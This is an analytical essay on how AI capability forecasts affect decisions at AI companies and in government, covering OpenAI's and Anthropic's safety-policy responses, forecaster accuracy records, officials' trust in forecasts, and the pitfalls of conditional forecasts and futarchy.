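Most of these actions followed an incident or a test. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes the August 7 measures to evaluations from the previous few days. Treating an existing model as dangerous because you can't rule out the danger is a cautious judgment that doesn't require predicting what a later model will do. Anthropic made a similar judgment in May 2025, when it put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them.

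The delay to the largest reinforcement learning run is better evidence that a forecast mattered. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. Nobody could test the model this run would produce, because it didn't exist yet, but OpenAI must have had some expectation of what it would be able to do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists the attack and the early evidence about Astra as the main reasons for slowing down, and adds that rapid internal progress made the work more urgent. The company wanted evidence from smaller runs before going ahead with the large one.

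The forecast may still have made little difference. The attack had shown that OpenAI's research environment was insecure, and the company would have needed to fix it even if it expected no further progress. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the two-week pause came in the aftermath of the attack, and that the company held back some larger runs for longer while it set higher security standards for them. It is unclear whether OpenAI would have stopped its largest run if it had made the same forecast in June, before the attack. None of the three posts includes a probability or an expected date for crossing a threshold, so outsiders can't tell how strong the forecast was or check whether it was right.

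OpenAI's actions also show how much discretion its framework leaves. In the 2025 version, the company promised to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On August 18, eleven days after it could no longer rule out that Astra was Critical, it still described the update as future work. Meanwhile, it had continued some training and testing of Astra under the stricter security rules. Those rules were arguably the safeguards it had promised to specify, but a company that had planned around an accurate forecast would have had them ready before August.

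OpenAI's earlier work on biology looks more like planning ahead. The company says that in June 2025, as its models approached its High threshold for biology, it described how it was strengthening safeguards, expanding testing and adding security controls. It had started this work before a model crossed the threshold, as its framework requires when a crossing looks likely. The prediction was probably easy, since test scores were already close to the threshold. Such a short-range forecast is useful if the safeguards take only a few months to build, but some security projects take years.

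### Confidential advice

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) and the Swift Centre both say they have influenced AI companies' safety decisions. Rosenberg, FRI's chief executive, says its advice is mostly about how dangerous AI could be in biology and cybersecurity and which safeguards would reduce the danger. The Swift Centre's representative has hinted that its work concerned tests for dangerous behaviour.

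These claims are more plausible because of what the forecasts are about. A company choosing between two safeguards needs to know how much each would reduce the risk. A conditional forecast can estimate that, while an estimate of when AGI will arrive doesn't compare the company's options. The Swift Centre's clients also pay for its help, which suggests they expect its advice to be useful.

But neither organisation has named a company or a decision, or said what the company would have done otherwise. Both benefit if funders believe they have influence. A company might also hire forecasters to justify a policy it has already chosen, or to reassure regulators. One client's statement that a forecast had made it choose a different safeguard would be stronger evidence of influence than a long list of unnamed companies.

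Some critics doubt that advising companies on their frameworks achieves much, because they think the frameworks are poor or that commercial pressure overrides them. One of these critics also worries that FRI's advice could have made the frameworks worse, since superforecasters in its 2022 tournament thought human extinction from AI very unlikely. Rosenberg replies that superforecasters and specialists have so far agreed fairly well about biology and cybersecurity, the subjects on which FRI mostly advises companies. His reply addresses the concern about extinction forecasts better than the one about commercial pressure.

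### Forecasts about competitors

Kokotajlo saw this pressure from inside OpenAI before he wrote *AI 2027*. He joined the company in 2022 as a governance researcher, and his job included forecasting AI progress. In 2024 he told the New York Times that he had urged Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to move resources from improving models to safety, and that Altman had seemed to agree but little had changed. Kokotajlo resigned that year, having lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. By his own account, having access that outside forecasters lack wasn't enough to change what the company did. This is one side of a dispute, though, and Altman could have believed the forecasts but disagreed about what to do, since an executive who expects AGI soon may conclude that the company should hurry.

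Anthropic's policy shows that this can happen even at a company that takes forecasts seriously. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original 2023 policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026, arguing that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

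In one published case, Anthropic changed its safety policy partly because of a prediction, and the change weakened its commitment. It now promises to delay a model that can automate AI research only under certain conditions. One is that it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. Another is that every competitor that has such a model or is close to having one can make a strong case that its own is safe, in which case Anthropic will delay until it matches their precautions. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in circumstances its commitments don't cover. It had other reasons for the rewrite, including its experience that fixed lists of safeguards for future models were too rigid.

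Under these rules, a forecast that Anthropic's next model will be able to automate research is a reason for more safeguards, but a forecast that a less careful competitor is three months behind releases Anthropic from its promise to wait. The second forecast is harder to get right, because Anthropic can't see inside other companies and its staff have commercial reasons to believe that competitors are close.

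OpenAI set itself a stricter test in 2025. It may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable protection, but it must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, so a forecast isn't enough. It must also announce the change publicly, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind may also consider what similar models are already available when it decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable.

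OpenAI's delay in August is the best evidence that competition doesn't fully determine what AI companies do. The company lost at least two weeks of some frontier training, and it estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the cost of the computing it covers. It accepted the delay and the expense while other companies were racing to build similar models. However, it released Astra less than four weeks after the first warning, and it had just suffered a public security failure, so carrying on as before would also have harmed it. Stronger evidence would be a company delaying training because it expected a dangerous model, even though it had suffered no incident and a competitor was close behind.

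## Do decision-makers distrust forecasts?

An official may think a forecast is likely to be wrong, dislike being given a number, or doubt the people who produced it. People call all three distrust, but each needs a different remedy. For example, a better track record won't help an official who is uncomfortable with percentages. An official can also believe a forecast and still not act on it, and experiments outside AI suggest this is common.

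### How accurate AI forecasts have been

About half of the officials interviewed about the US intelligence community's unused prediction market raised doubts about its accuracy, often because they did not know its track record. People who doubt forecasts of AI's abilities have better reasons.

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 172 questions, and 38 now have answers. For four of those 38, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) calculated the probability each group of participants had given to the results AI systems later achieved.

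| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four outcomes depended on language models getting better at reasoning, so they are closer to a single test than to four independent ones. On any one of them, the experts gave the outcome only two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. Multiplying each group's probabilities together would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but that calculation is valid only if the outcomes were independent.

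The participants overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024, so they did not underestimate technology in general. The median superforecaster predicted 0.32 million tonnes and the median expert 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate.

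FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) started in June 2025, when AI was already far more capable. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 experts as the kind of people policymakers would be most inclined to consult. These experts have still predicted slower progress than occurred on several questions about AI's abilities.

| Question | Median expert forecast | What happened |
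|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, whose problems might take a doctoral student days | 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Longest software task AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long it takes a human expert | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 8, 2026 |
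| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem | 10% chance by 2027 | AI appears to have solved one in September 2026 |

The FrontierMath and Millennium results come from Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours and argued in 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so he has some reason to dwell on forecasts that underestimated progress. He also reports his own mistakes, including giving AI a 7 percent chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. FRI writes in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that the median expert on its own panel appears to be "substantially underestimating" progress, and that its earlier research found the same.

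The programming result is less dramatic than it looks because, as a reader of FRI's post pointed out, the test had only 15 problems, so a score of 33 percent means the model solved five. The software tasks are better evidence, because the experts made their forecasts only months ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the record task length was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20 and had doubled before it closed on May 11. On these tasks, superforecasters expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did.

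The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous mathematical questions that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000, each with a prize. Some of the low forecasts may have partly reflected the rules for awarding the prize. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), many panellists with low forecasts pointed out that the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before it makes an award, which seemed to them to rule out 2027 almost regardless of what AI could do. But most forecasters also misjudged how soon AI could do the mathematics. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve such a problem. According to Alexander, even in the summer of 2026 top forecasters put the chance of it happening that year at 5 percent.

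Some forecasts did much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey in which 421 people predicted what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. Their median forecast for the best FrontierMath score was 40 percent, and the actual figure was 40.7. They slightly overestimated the best score on a software repair test (88 percent forecast, 81 actual). They underestimated the score on a cybersecurity test (62 percent forecast, 82 actual) and the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI ($16 billion forecast, $30.4 billion actual). They also gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to "high", which it did.

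Unlike the LEAP experts, these respondents were forecasting only a year ahead, and most had come to the survey through a newsletter and social media posts about AI. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Respondents who expected this after 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it sooner, so enthusiasm about AI probably doesn't explain the group's accuracy. The short horizon seems to have helped more.

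Forecasters have also been better at predicting AI's broad economic effects than its abilities. Most expected little change in GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees they were right. A minister planning unemployment benefits therefore has less reason to dismiss forecasts than an official planning defences against AI-assisted hacking.

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI's abilities, so a decision-maker can adjust for the error. The invented funder, who switches to fast work at 46 percent, might reasonably treat a panel's 40 percent as higher. The size of the adjustment is a matter of judgment, because progress could slow just as forecasters learn to expect more. But past underestimates are a poor reason to plan as if nothing will happen.

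### Discomfort with numbers

Experts often avoid giving numerical probabilities. At a June 2026 conference reported by Harvard Kennedy School (2026), Philip Tetlock said that a phrase like "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from a 20 to an 80 percent chance. He thinks prominent experts gain little from being more precise, because they can at best tie with their rivals and could lose status.

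A better reason officials sometimes give for preferring words is that a percentage could make a guess look like knowledge and encourage rash decisions. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman, with Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser, tested this in a 2017 article, *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, by giving national security professionals hypothetical decisions with probabilities stated as numbers for some and as words for others. Those given numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering further information.

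The numbers made participants more cautious in the experiment, which suggests that giving officials percentages is safer than critics feared. But the participants were not answering to a president or spending a real budget, and the experiment doesn't show that they would have asked for a forecast if they hadn't been given one.

Numbers caused more problems when the professionals had to make their own estimates. Using percentages instead of words made them more overconfident, especially if they were already poor estimators. In a much larger 2025 study, *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman analysed over 60,000 judgments by nearly 2,000 national security officials from NATO members and partner countries. When they gave a statement a 90 percent chance of being true, it was true less than 60 percent of the time.

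This overconfidence could easily look like distrust of forecasters. Suppose an official is 90 percent sure that no AI company will have a dangerous cyber model within a year, and a forecaster says 60 percent. The official may think the forecaster is timid or badly informed, even though officials who are that sure turn out to be right closer to 60 percent of the time than 90. Friedman found that about two minutes of training noticeably improved officials' estimates, but nobody has shown that it makes them more likely to act on other people's forecasts.

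Friedman, Tetlock and others also examined 888,328 forecasts from geopolitical tournaments in a 2018 article, *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*. They found that rounding the forecasts into broad categories, like the verbal ones intelligence analysts use, consistently made them less accurate. This is a good argument for recording forecasts as numbers, but it doesn't resolve the Founders Pledge employee's doubt that a couple of points of extra precision would change what any important institution does.

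American officials mostly said in interviews that they preferred percentages to vague words. Doubts about accuracy therefore seem to explain unused forecasts better than discomfort with numbers does. However, people who dislike numbers may be less likely to agree to an interview about forecasting.

### Doubts about the source

Alexander writes that it is hard to get politicians to take forecasts seriously, but easy to convince effective altruists and rationalists (members of a related movement devoted to clearer thinking). This is perhaps partly because effective altruists and rationalists know and like the forecasters. The same connection could make others distrust the forecasts. For example, Open Philanthropy helped pay for LEAP, and an official who thinks effective altruists exaggerate the dangers of AI might expect the panel to do so too.

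LEAP's results don't fit that suspicion. Murphy and colleagues found that the median expert expected much slower progress than the heads of AI companies did. One co-author, Arvind Narayanan, is a Princeton computer scientist well known for doubting that AI will transform society quickly. Forecasts also differed only slightly between computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy specialists, so an official who trusted just one of these groups would have heard much the same forecast whichever it was.

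Critics have also found faults in the panel's questions. LEAP asked its members to choose between scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, and the average expert gave the slow one a 28 percent chance. Murphy and colleagues describe the slow scenario as a plateau close to current abilities. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argues that the scenario is quite optimistic, and that on household robots it is more optimistic than a Morgan Stanley analyst known for his enthusiasm about the technology. If so, a panellist who expected even less progress had no suitable option, and readers should be careful with the 28 percent. The criticism doesn't affect the forecasts of test scores.

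Todd concludes that recent predictions by the heads of AI companies were only a little too optimistic, even though their commercial interest is a sound reason for suspicion. He says that someone who allowed 6 to 18 months for whatever they promised in six would have done well. He also thinks that *AI 2027*, the scenario Vice President Vance read without accepting its pace, was among the more accurate forecasts, with events moving 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the story. An official who discounted both for their obvious bias and relied on a carefully balanced panel would have been further off about what AI could do.

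The heads of AI companies may have been accurate because they had seen unreleased models, or because they are always optimistic and progress happened to be fast. Eighteen months of results can't distinguish between these explanations, which lead to different advice if progress slows. This record therefore doesn't mean officials should simply believe the companies.

Officials in other fields are influenced by who gives the advice. *Weighing the Evidence*, by the economists Eva Vivalt, Aidan Coville and Sampada KC, reports experiments at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops, where participants chose between hypothetical programmes to raise school enrolment. Policymakers were willing to accept a programme that raised enrolment by 6.3 percentage points less if a local expert recommended it. Most real programmes of this kind raise enrolment by less than that in total. The preference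 isn't necessarily irrational, because a local expert may know something that a foreign study leaves out.

Some officials may never accept AI forecasters as a full substitute for a person. At the Harvard conference, Juliette Kayyem, a former assistant secretary of homeland security, welcomed predictive tools "up to the point of decision" but wanted a human to remain responsible for what follows. Her concern is accountability more than accuracy, so more accurate forecasts would not change her view.

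### When officials believe the evidence

The best evidence on whether informed officials act comes from studies of how they respond to research outside AI. In 2021, Jonas Hjort, Diana Moreira, Gautam Rao and Juan Francisco Santini published *How Research Affects Policy*, which reports two experiments covering 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one, they offered mayors and other local officials the chance to learn the results of policy evaluations. The officials were willing to pay for the information, valued larger studies more, and changed their beliefs when they saw the results.

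In the other experiment, researchers told a randomly chosen group of mayors about studies showing that reminder letters persuade more people to pay their taxes. This made the mayors' municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters, an increase of about a third over the comparison group. The experiment shows more clearly than any of the evidence about AI forecasts that information can change policy. But about nine in ten of the informed mayors did what they would have done anyway.

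Reminder letters are close to an ideal case for research to influence policy. They are cheap, uncontroversial and within a mayor's power, and mayors learned from the research what would happen if they acted. A forecast that AI will soon automate most programming has none of these advantages, so 10 percentage points is probably closer to the largest effect a forecast could have than to a typical one.

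American cities provide a harder test of the idea that disbelief is the main obstacle. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (Stefano DellaVigna, Woojin Kim and Elizabeth Linos, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 cities had run with a national team of behavioural scientists. Each trial tested a small change to how the city communicated with residents, such as a reworded letter. The cities had little reason to distrust the evidence, since they had tested the changes on their own residents, yet they later adopted them in 27 percent of cases.

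The best predictor of whether a city kept a change was whether it had already been sending the letter. The strength of the results predicted little. Cities adopted the new version 67 percent of the time when the trial altered an existing communication, but only 12 percent of the time when it required a new one. DellaVigna and his co-authors attribute this mainly to organisational inertia. A reworded letter goes out again the next year unless somebody stops it, while a new letter needs someone to write it, a budget, and a place in the calendar.

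The researchers did not randomly assign trials to use existing letters, so some of the gap could have other causes, but it is too large to ignore. If the same rates applied to the invented funder, fitting a forecast into an existing routine would make action more than five times as likely, whereas guaranteeing that the forecast was believed only doubled the value of the information. An AI company that already checks its alert thresholds every few months has such a routine, but a ministry may have to create an office before it can respond to a forecast.

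Decision-makers who trust forecasts can still misread them. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), Vivalt and Coville showed policymakers, practitioners and researchers the results of programme evaluations. The participants changed their estimates more after good news than after bad news, and paid too little attention to how uncertain each result was. If officials treat AI forecasts in the same way, they will give too little weight to warnings. They will also treat a median date of 2050 for AGI as more certain than it is, although LEAP's median expert gave a 25% chance of a date before 2039 and a 25% chance of one after 2065.

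All of these studies concern research findings or hypothetical choices. Vivalt said in 2026 that she knew of no randomised trial of whether forecasts change decisions and that she was planning one, but no results appear to be public yet. Without such a trial, the claim that officials would act on forecasts if they trusted them is a guess, and the evidence from the American cities is a reason to doubt it.

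### Ways to earn trust

Publishing a track record is the obvious way to answer doubts about accuracy, and it works best when the record covers questions like the one at hand. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters with good records in geopolitics were more surprised by developments in AI than the experts were. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions so far and how dangerous they thought AI, or any other threat, would be by 2100, so officials can't yet use the scores to decide whose estimate of extinction risk to believe.

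FRI hopes to identify the LEAP members who are best at forecasting AI and see what they think about other questions. Their views would be more useful to officials than another median, but some members will look skilled because they were lucky. If 339 people guessed at random whether each of eight results would be above or below a given figure, about one of them would get all eight right. People who expected rapid progress everywhere have also tended to do well on recent questions about AI's abilities. To show skill, a forecaster should also have predicted where progress would be slow, for example in the economic statistics.

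Published reasoning lets an official judge a forecast without taking anyone's word for it. LEAP's participants have written 1.7 million words of explanation. On the Millennium problems, their explanations show that some thought AI lacked creativity, while others thought the prize rules made an early award impossible. An official interested in what AI can do should care about the first group and disregard the second, but couldn't tell the two groups apart if given only a figure of 10 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains a single forecaster's reasoning at greater length.

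Explanations can also mislead, since a wrong forecast may come with a persuasive argument. Panellists who gave a low chance of a Millennium problem being solved pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven in 25 years. Superforecasters learn to start from past rates like this, which is sensible, but the reasoning failed here because AI had let people do mathematics faster. An official who read only the panellists' argument would probably have found it more convincing than the probability alone.

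The quickest way to get officials to listen to forecasts may be to recruit forecasters they already respect, if policymakers elsewhere are as loyal to familiar experts as those in the enrolment experiments were. LEAP tried this by choosing prominent people, but they still underestimated AI. An organisation could instead ask a trusted adviser to present forecasts from people with better records and explain where those forecasts differ from the official's own view. The adviser would need to be willing to present unwelcome forecasts, and Tetlock's point about status suggests that many senior experts would rather not.

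## Do forecasts answer the questions being decided?

An official can trust a forecast completely and still have no use for it if it doesn't help with the decision at hand. Officials need help choosing between options, while forecasters need questions that someone can score later. One question can sometimes meet both needs, but changes that make it easier to score often make it less relevant to the choice.

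### What scoring leaves out

Scoring a forecast requires clear resolution criteria and preferably a near date, because forecasters can't learn from a result that is decades away. But a minister may wonder whether AI is becoming dangerous enough to regulate. To score an answer, someone has to define "dangerous enough", and a definition precise enough for scoring will leave out some of what worries the minister.

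A well-known Metaculus question asks when the first "weakly general" AI will arrive. To qualify, a single system must pass a form of the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person. It must also work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, match a student at the 75th percentile on the maths section of the SAT (an American university entrance exam), and explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports a count by Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, in which only the Atari test remained unmet by February 2026. He credited the other three to three different models, although the question asks for one system.

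Suppose a minister had to decide that month whether developers must pass an outside cybersecurity test before releasing a model. The minister would want to know when models will be able to break into well-defended systems. Whether a model can finish *Montezuma's Revenge* doesn't establish whether it can do this. The minister would also want to know how much damage the tests would prevent and what they would cost, and an arrival date can't show either. The forecast had value of information for this decision only if some date would have changed the minister's mind.

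A more relevant question would be whether, by the end of next year, a government laboratory will report that a released model broke into a specified set of systems without human help. But that question is harder to use in a forecast, because the laboratory might not publish its results or might test too few models. The answer would then be "no" even if a released model could break into those systems.

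Some question-writers have looked for ways to rely less on questions that a clear source can settle. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023), a long list of topics, marks which ones suit tournaments and which need rough numerical estimates or longer research. It also suggests a "resolution council" whose members would use their own judgment to settle questions with no clear source, so forecasters would partly be predicting the council's opinions.

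*Improving judgments of existential risk* recommends reciprocal scoring, in which top forecasters predict each other's judgments, so organisers can score them without waiting for the event. This works only if the group is roughly right. In the 2022 tournament, a forecaster who exactly predicted the superforecasters' 2.3 percent for an Olympiad gold medal would have earned a high reciprocal score for a very poor forecast.

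### Finding the right question

Eli Lifland, then an active forecaster on Metaculus, said in 2021 that crowd forecasts should be able to help with AI strategy but that he knew of few cases where they had. He named three bottlenecks: writing questions that matter to a decision, getting forecasters to spend time on them, and getting forecasters to share what they know.

The platforms were partly responsible for the last two. Metaculus's leaderboard rewarded people for answering many questions quickly, and Lifland spent several months forecasting every question due to close within a year and a half. When he explained his reasoning, other forecasters moved towards his number and he lost his advantage, which gave him a reason to keep quiet. In an AI tournament that Open Philanthropy funded, each question he looked at attracted only 25 to 35 forecasters, and forecasting well seemed to be mostly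 a matter of extending trend lines.

Lifland doubted that unwillingness to use forecasts was the main obstacle among effective altruists, because he had seen organisations that wanted forecasts get little they could use. One of his suggestions was to pair someone who expected transformative AI by 2030 with someone who expected it after 2100, and have them find a near-term event they disagreed about. The outcome of that event would show whose picture of AI was more accurate.

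AI forecasters have since made forecasting time much cheaper, and they have no leaderboard position to protect. The first bottleneck remains, and it may be worse in government than Lifland supposed. James Newport, a former senior policy adviser at the British Treasury who now directs the Swift Centre, wrote in 2026 that senior officials often don't know which risks they should be looking at. People who build AI forecasting tools, some of them in government, told him that once a tool worked fairly well, users wanted help identifying the right question more than they wanted a probability.

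Newport has a commercial interest in this view, since the Swift Centre sells that kind of help, and his evidence is conversations that nobody else can check. But his view fits what American officials said about the intelligence market, and Weiss's condition that someone must have identified what information a decision needs. If Newport is right, forecasters can't fix the problem by asking officials for better questions, because the officials don't have them yet. Someone would first have to do the strategic analysis of working out what the options are and what could go wrong with each.

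Newport still sees a use for numbers in that work. Two people who both call an outcome "likely" may discover that their estimates are 40 percentage points apart, and arguing about why can reveal what the decision depends on. The minister may never see the number, because the minister's office might well send it back as too technical, but it could still improve the advice. Forecasters can also write questions with the officials who will use them, as some have done with Czech ministries.

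### Numbers without reasons

Even a relevant forecast can be hard to use if it comes without an explanation. Dan Schwarz, who worked on Google's prediction market and later at Metaculus, makes this complaint in *The rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* (2024). He reports that senior people often glance at a chart of past accuracy, nod, and ask "but how I am supposed to use this?", even when he has chosen questions highly relevant to them.

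In one of his examples, Google DeepMind published a paper that included forecasts by the Swift Centre of when AI would gain dangerous capabilities. The forecasters disagreed substantially. According to Schwarz, the paper listed a few sources of the disagreement but gave no complete argument for any of the forecasts, so readers could not tell which forecasters to believe.

Tournaments discourage explanations partly because organisers need dozens of questions to tell good forecasters from lucky ones. Spending ten hours on each of 30 questions would take 300 hours, or more than seven working weeks, so most forecasters settle for quick, roughly accurate estimates.

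How an official should interpret a forecast also depends on the reasons behind it. Suppose an official starts with even odds that a company is hiding a dangerous model, and two advisers each put the probability at 70 percent. If the advisers relied on separate evidence, the official should combine it and arrive at about 84 percent, but if both relied on the same leaked memo, the official should arrive at 70 percent.

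Schwarz wants forecasters to publish their facts, their arguments and, where possible, a simple model with numbers that readers can change. An official who knows that a chip export rule is about to lapse could then correct the forecast instead of discarding it. Schwarz's company, FutureSearch, sells forecasts of this kind. His complaint applies less to expert panels such as LEAP, which collects long explanations.

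A bare number is enough when the user already understands the choice. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only the chance of rain. Commenters on Schwarz's essay also mentioned elections and sudden shifts in a forecast as cases where bare numbers help, since a shift can warn people that something has changed. Schwarz agreed that shifts were probably the best case for bare numbers, but said that a campaign deciding where to advertise needs to know why people vote as they do.

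Platforms have started to pay for explanations. RAND and Metaculus ran a student competition with 21 policy questions on subjects such as coups in Africa, and gave prizes for comments that identified what would drive the outcome. The top commenter won $1,600, while the most accurate forecaster won $927.

### Forecasts of what a policy would do

Conditional forecasts are the main remedy for irrelevant questions. For example, forecasters can estimate the chance of a serious AI accident twice, once assuming that the government adopts a safety rule and once assuming that it doesn't. A prediction market can do the same by cancelling all bets conditional on the option the government doesn't choose. Rosenberg says that in FRI's experience these forecasts often help decision-makers most.

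A government's reasons for adopting a policy may also affect the outcome. *Prediction market does not imply causation*, by the blogger Dynomight, discusses a 2022 market, run with points instead of money, on whether anyone would launch a nuclear weapon in combat that year. Its prices implied an 18 percent chance if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine and 5.4 percent if it didn't. The traders may have thought a no-fly zone would lead to war. Or they may have thought NATO leaders bold enough to declare one would also take other dangerous steps, in which case the zone itself might add little risk.

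An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the next generation of AI models is highly dangerous. If it is, the government will probably notice and has an 80 percent chance of adopting a safety rule. Serious harm then follows 30 percent of the time with the rule and 40 percent without it. If the danger is low, the government has only a 10 percent chance of adopting the rule, and harm follows 2 percent of the time with it and 4 percent without. The rule reduces harm in both situations. In 10,000 such cases, the results would be

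| Situation | Cases | Cases with serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| High danger, rule adopted | 1,600 | 480 |
| High danger, no rule | 400 | 160 |
| Low danger, rule adopted | 800 | 16 |
| Low danger, no rule | 7,200 | 288 |

The government adopts the rule in 2,400 cases, and 496 of them (about 21 percent) end in harm. Of the 7,600 cases without the rule, 448 (about 6 percent) end in harm. These conditional forecasts are correct, and a minister who compared them would conclude that the rule more than triples the risk.

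If the rule were imposed in every case, harm would occur in 600 of the 2,000 high-danger cases and 160 of the 8,000 low-danger ones, or 7.6 percent overall, compared with 11.2 percent if it were never imposed. The conditional forecasts make the rule look harmful because its adoption is a sign of danger, much as people who take medicine are sicker on average than people who don't. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, a later essay by Dynomight, distinguishes observing that something has happened from making it happen.

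The same caution applies to real AI forecasts. LEAP's median expert expected far fewer deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progress is rapid than if it is slow. The gap is not an estimate of how many lives a government would save by speeding up AI, because strong economic growth, for example, could both pay for faster AI progress and reduce disease.

### How question-writers try to avoid the error

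Question-writers could ask separately about each level of danger. In the invented example, if danger is high, forecasters would give 30 percent with the rule and 40 percent without it. If danger is low, they would give 2 percent and 4 percent. The minister could then see that the rule helps. But question-writers would need a measure of danger that a referee could apply, and they would have to include every other factor that affects both the policy and the outcome. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 essay, warns that the number of markets grows exponentially with the number of such factors. Ten factors with two possible values each would produce 1,024 combinations, each needing one forecast with the rule and another without it.

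Choosing at random solves the problem completely, because the result of a coin toss doesn't depend on how dangerous AI is. This works even if only a few decisions are random. Dynomight suggests that the decision-maker roll a 20-sided die, choose at random if it lands on one particular number, and otherwise cancel the bets and decide normally. A funder with a hundred similar proposals could do this easily. A regulator could randomise which companies it inspects first, but a government is unlikely to decide on a national AI law at random.

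Robin Hanson, who proposed governing by conditional markets ("futarchy"), thinks the flaw is real but avoidable. He explains in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that the bias appears when new information reaches the decision-maker after the forecast but before the decision. If forecasters know everything the government knows when it decides, they learn nothing new about the danger from its choice. Hanson therefore suggests announcing the timing of a decision just before making it and letting people with inside information trade.

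An experiment by Bolton Bailey, which Hanson discusses, illustrates the timing problem. Traders could bet on two coins, and Bailey would flip only the one with the higher price. Coin A had a 60 percent chance of landing heads. Coin B was a trick coin, with a 59 percent chance of being the type that always landed heads and a 41 percent chance of being the type that always landed tails. Bailey would reveal coin B's type a day before trading closed, so traders knew he would flip it only if it always landed heads, and they priced it well above coin A. The prices became reliable once everyone knew coin B's type.

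Hanson's remedy is harder to apply to AI. A government may base its decision on classified reports or a company's confidential tests, and the people who have seen them usually can't share what they know, let alone bet on it. Setting the decision date before the outcome date rules out the harm causing the policy, but an earlier danger could still cause both.

Forecasters can also answer a different question, such as how likely harm would be if the government adopted the rule regardless of what it learned about the danger. The minister needs this answer, but nobody can score the forecast directly if the government's decision depends on what it learned, as it usually does. Some of the most useful forecasts about AI safeguards are therefore also among the hardest to check. Rosenberg says prediction markets have no good way to collect causal forecasts about policy, and he often prefers to pay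 experts and skilled forecasters for their answers.

### Conditional trees

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) is one of the few studies that have tried to improve forecasting questions rather than answers. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each participant estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction (defined as fewer than 5,000 people surviving) by 2100. They then named plausible earlier events that would change their estimate, often linking several in a sequence, or "tree". The researchers turned these suggestions into 75 forecasting questions.

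The wording had to keep the expert's idea while giving a referee something to check. For example, one question asks whether AI will take basic freedoms away from large numbers of people by 2030. The answer is yes if AI systems in some country do at least one of several things, such as freezing the assets of 1 percent of the population for over a year or keeping 5 percent of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Keeping 4 percent from voting wouldn't count, although it would surely alarm the experts who worry about such things.

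The researchers measured how informative a question was by asking eight superforecasters how likely the event was and how their estimate of the chance of extinction would change if it happened. Each question's score was the share of a person's uncertainty about extinction that the answer would be expected to remove. A question scores low if the event is shocking but has almost no chance of happening, or if it is likely but would change nobody's mind. The researchers compared 13 of their questions with ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold.

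| Question | Where it came from | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people by 2050 and the world responds ineffectively | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI takes basic freedoms from many people by 2030 | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | Interviews | 1.68% |
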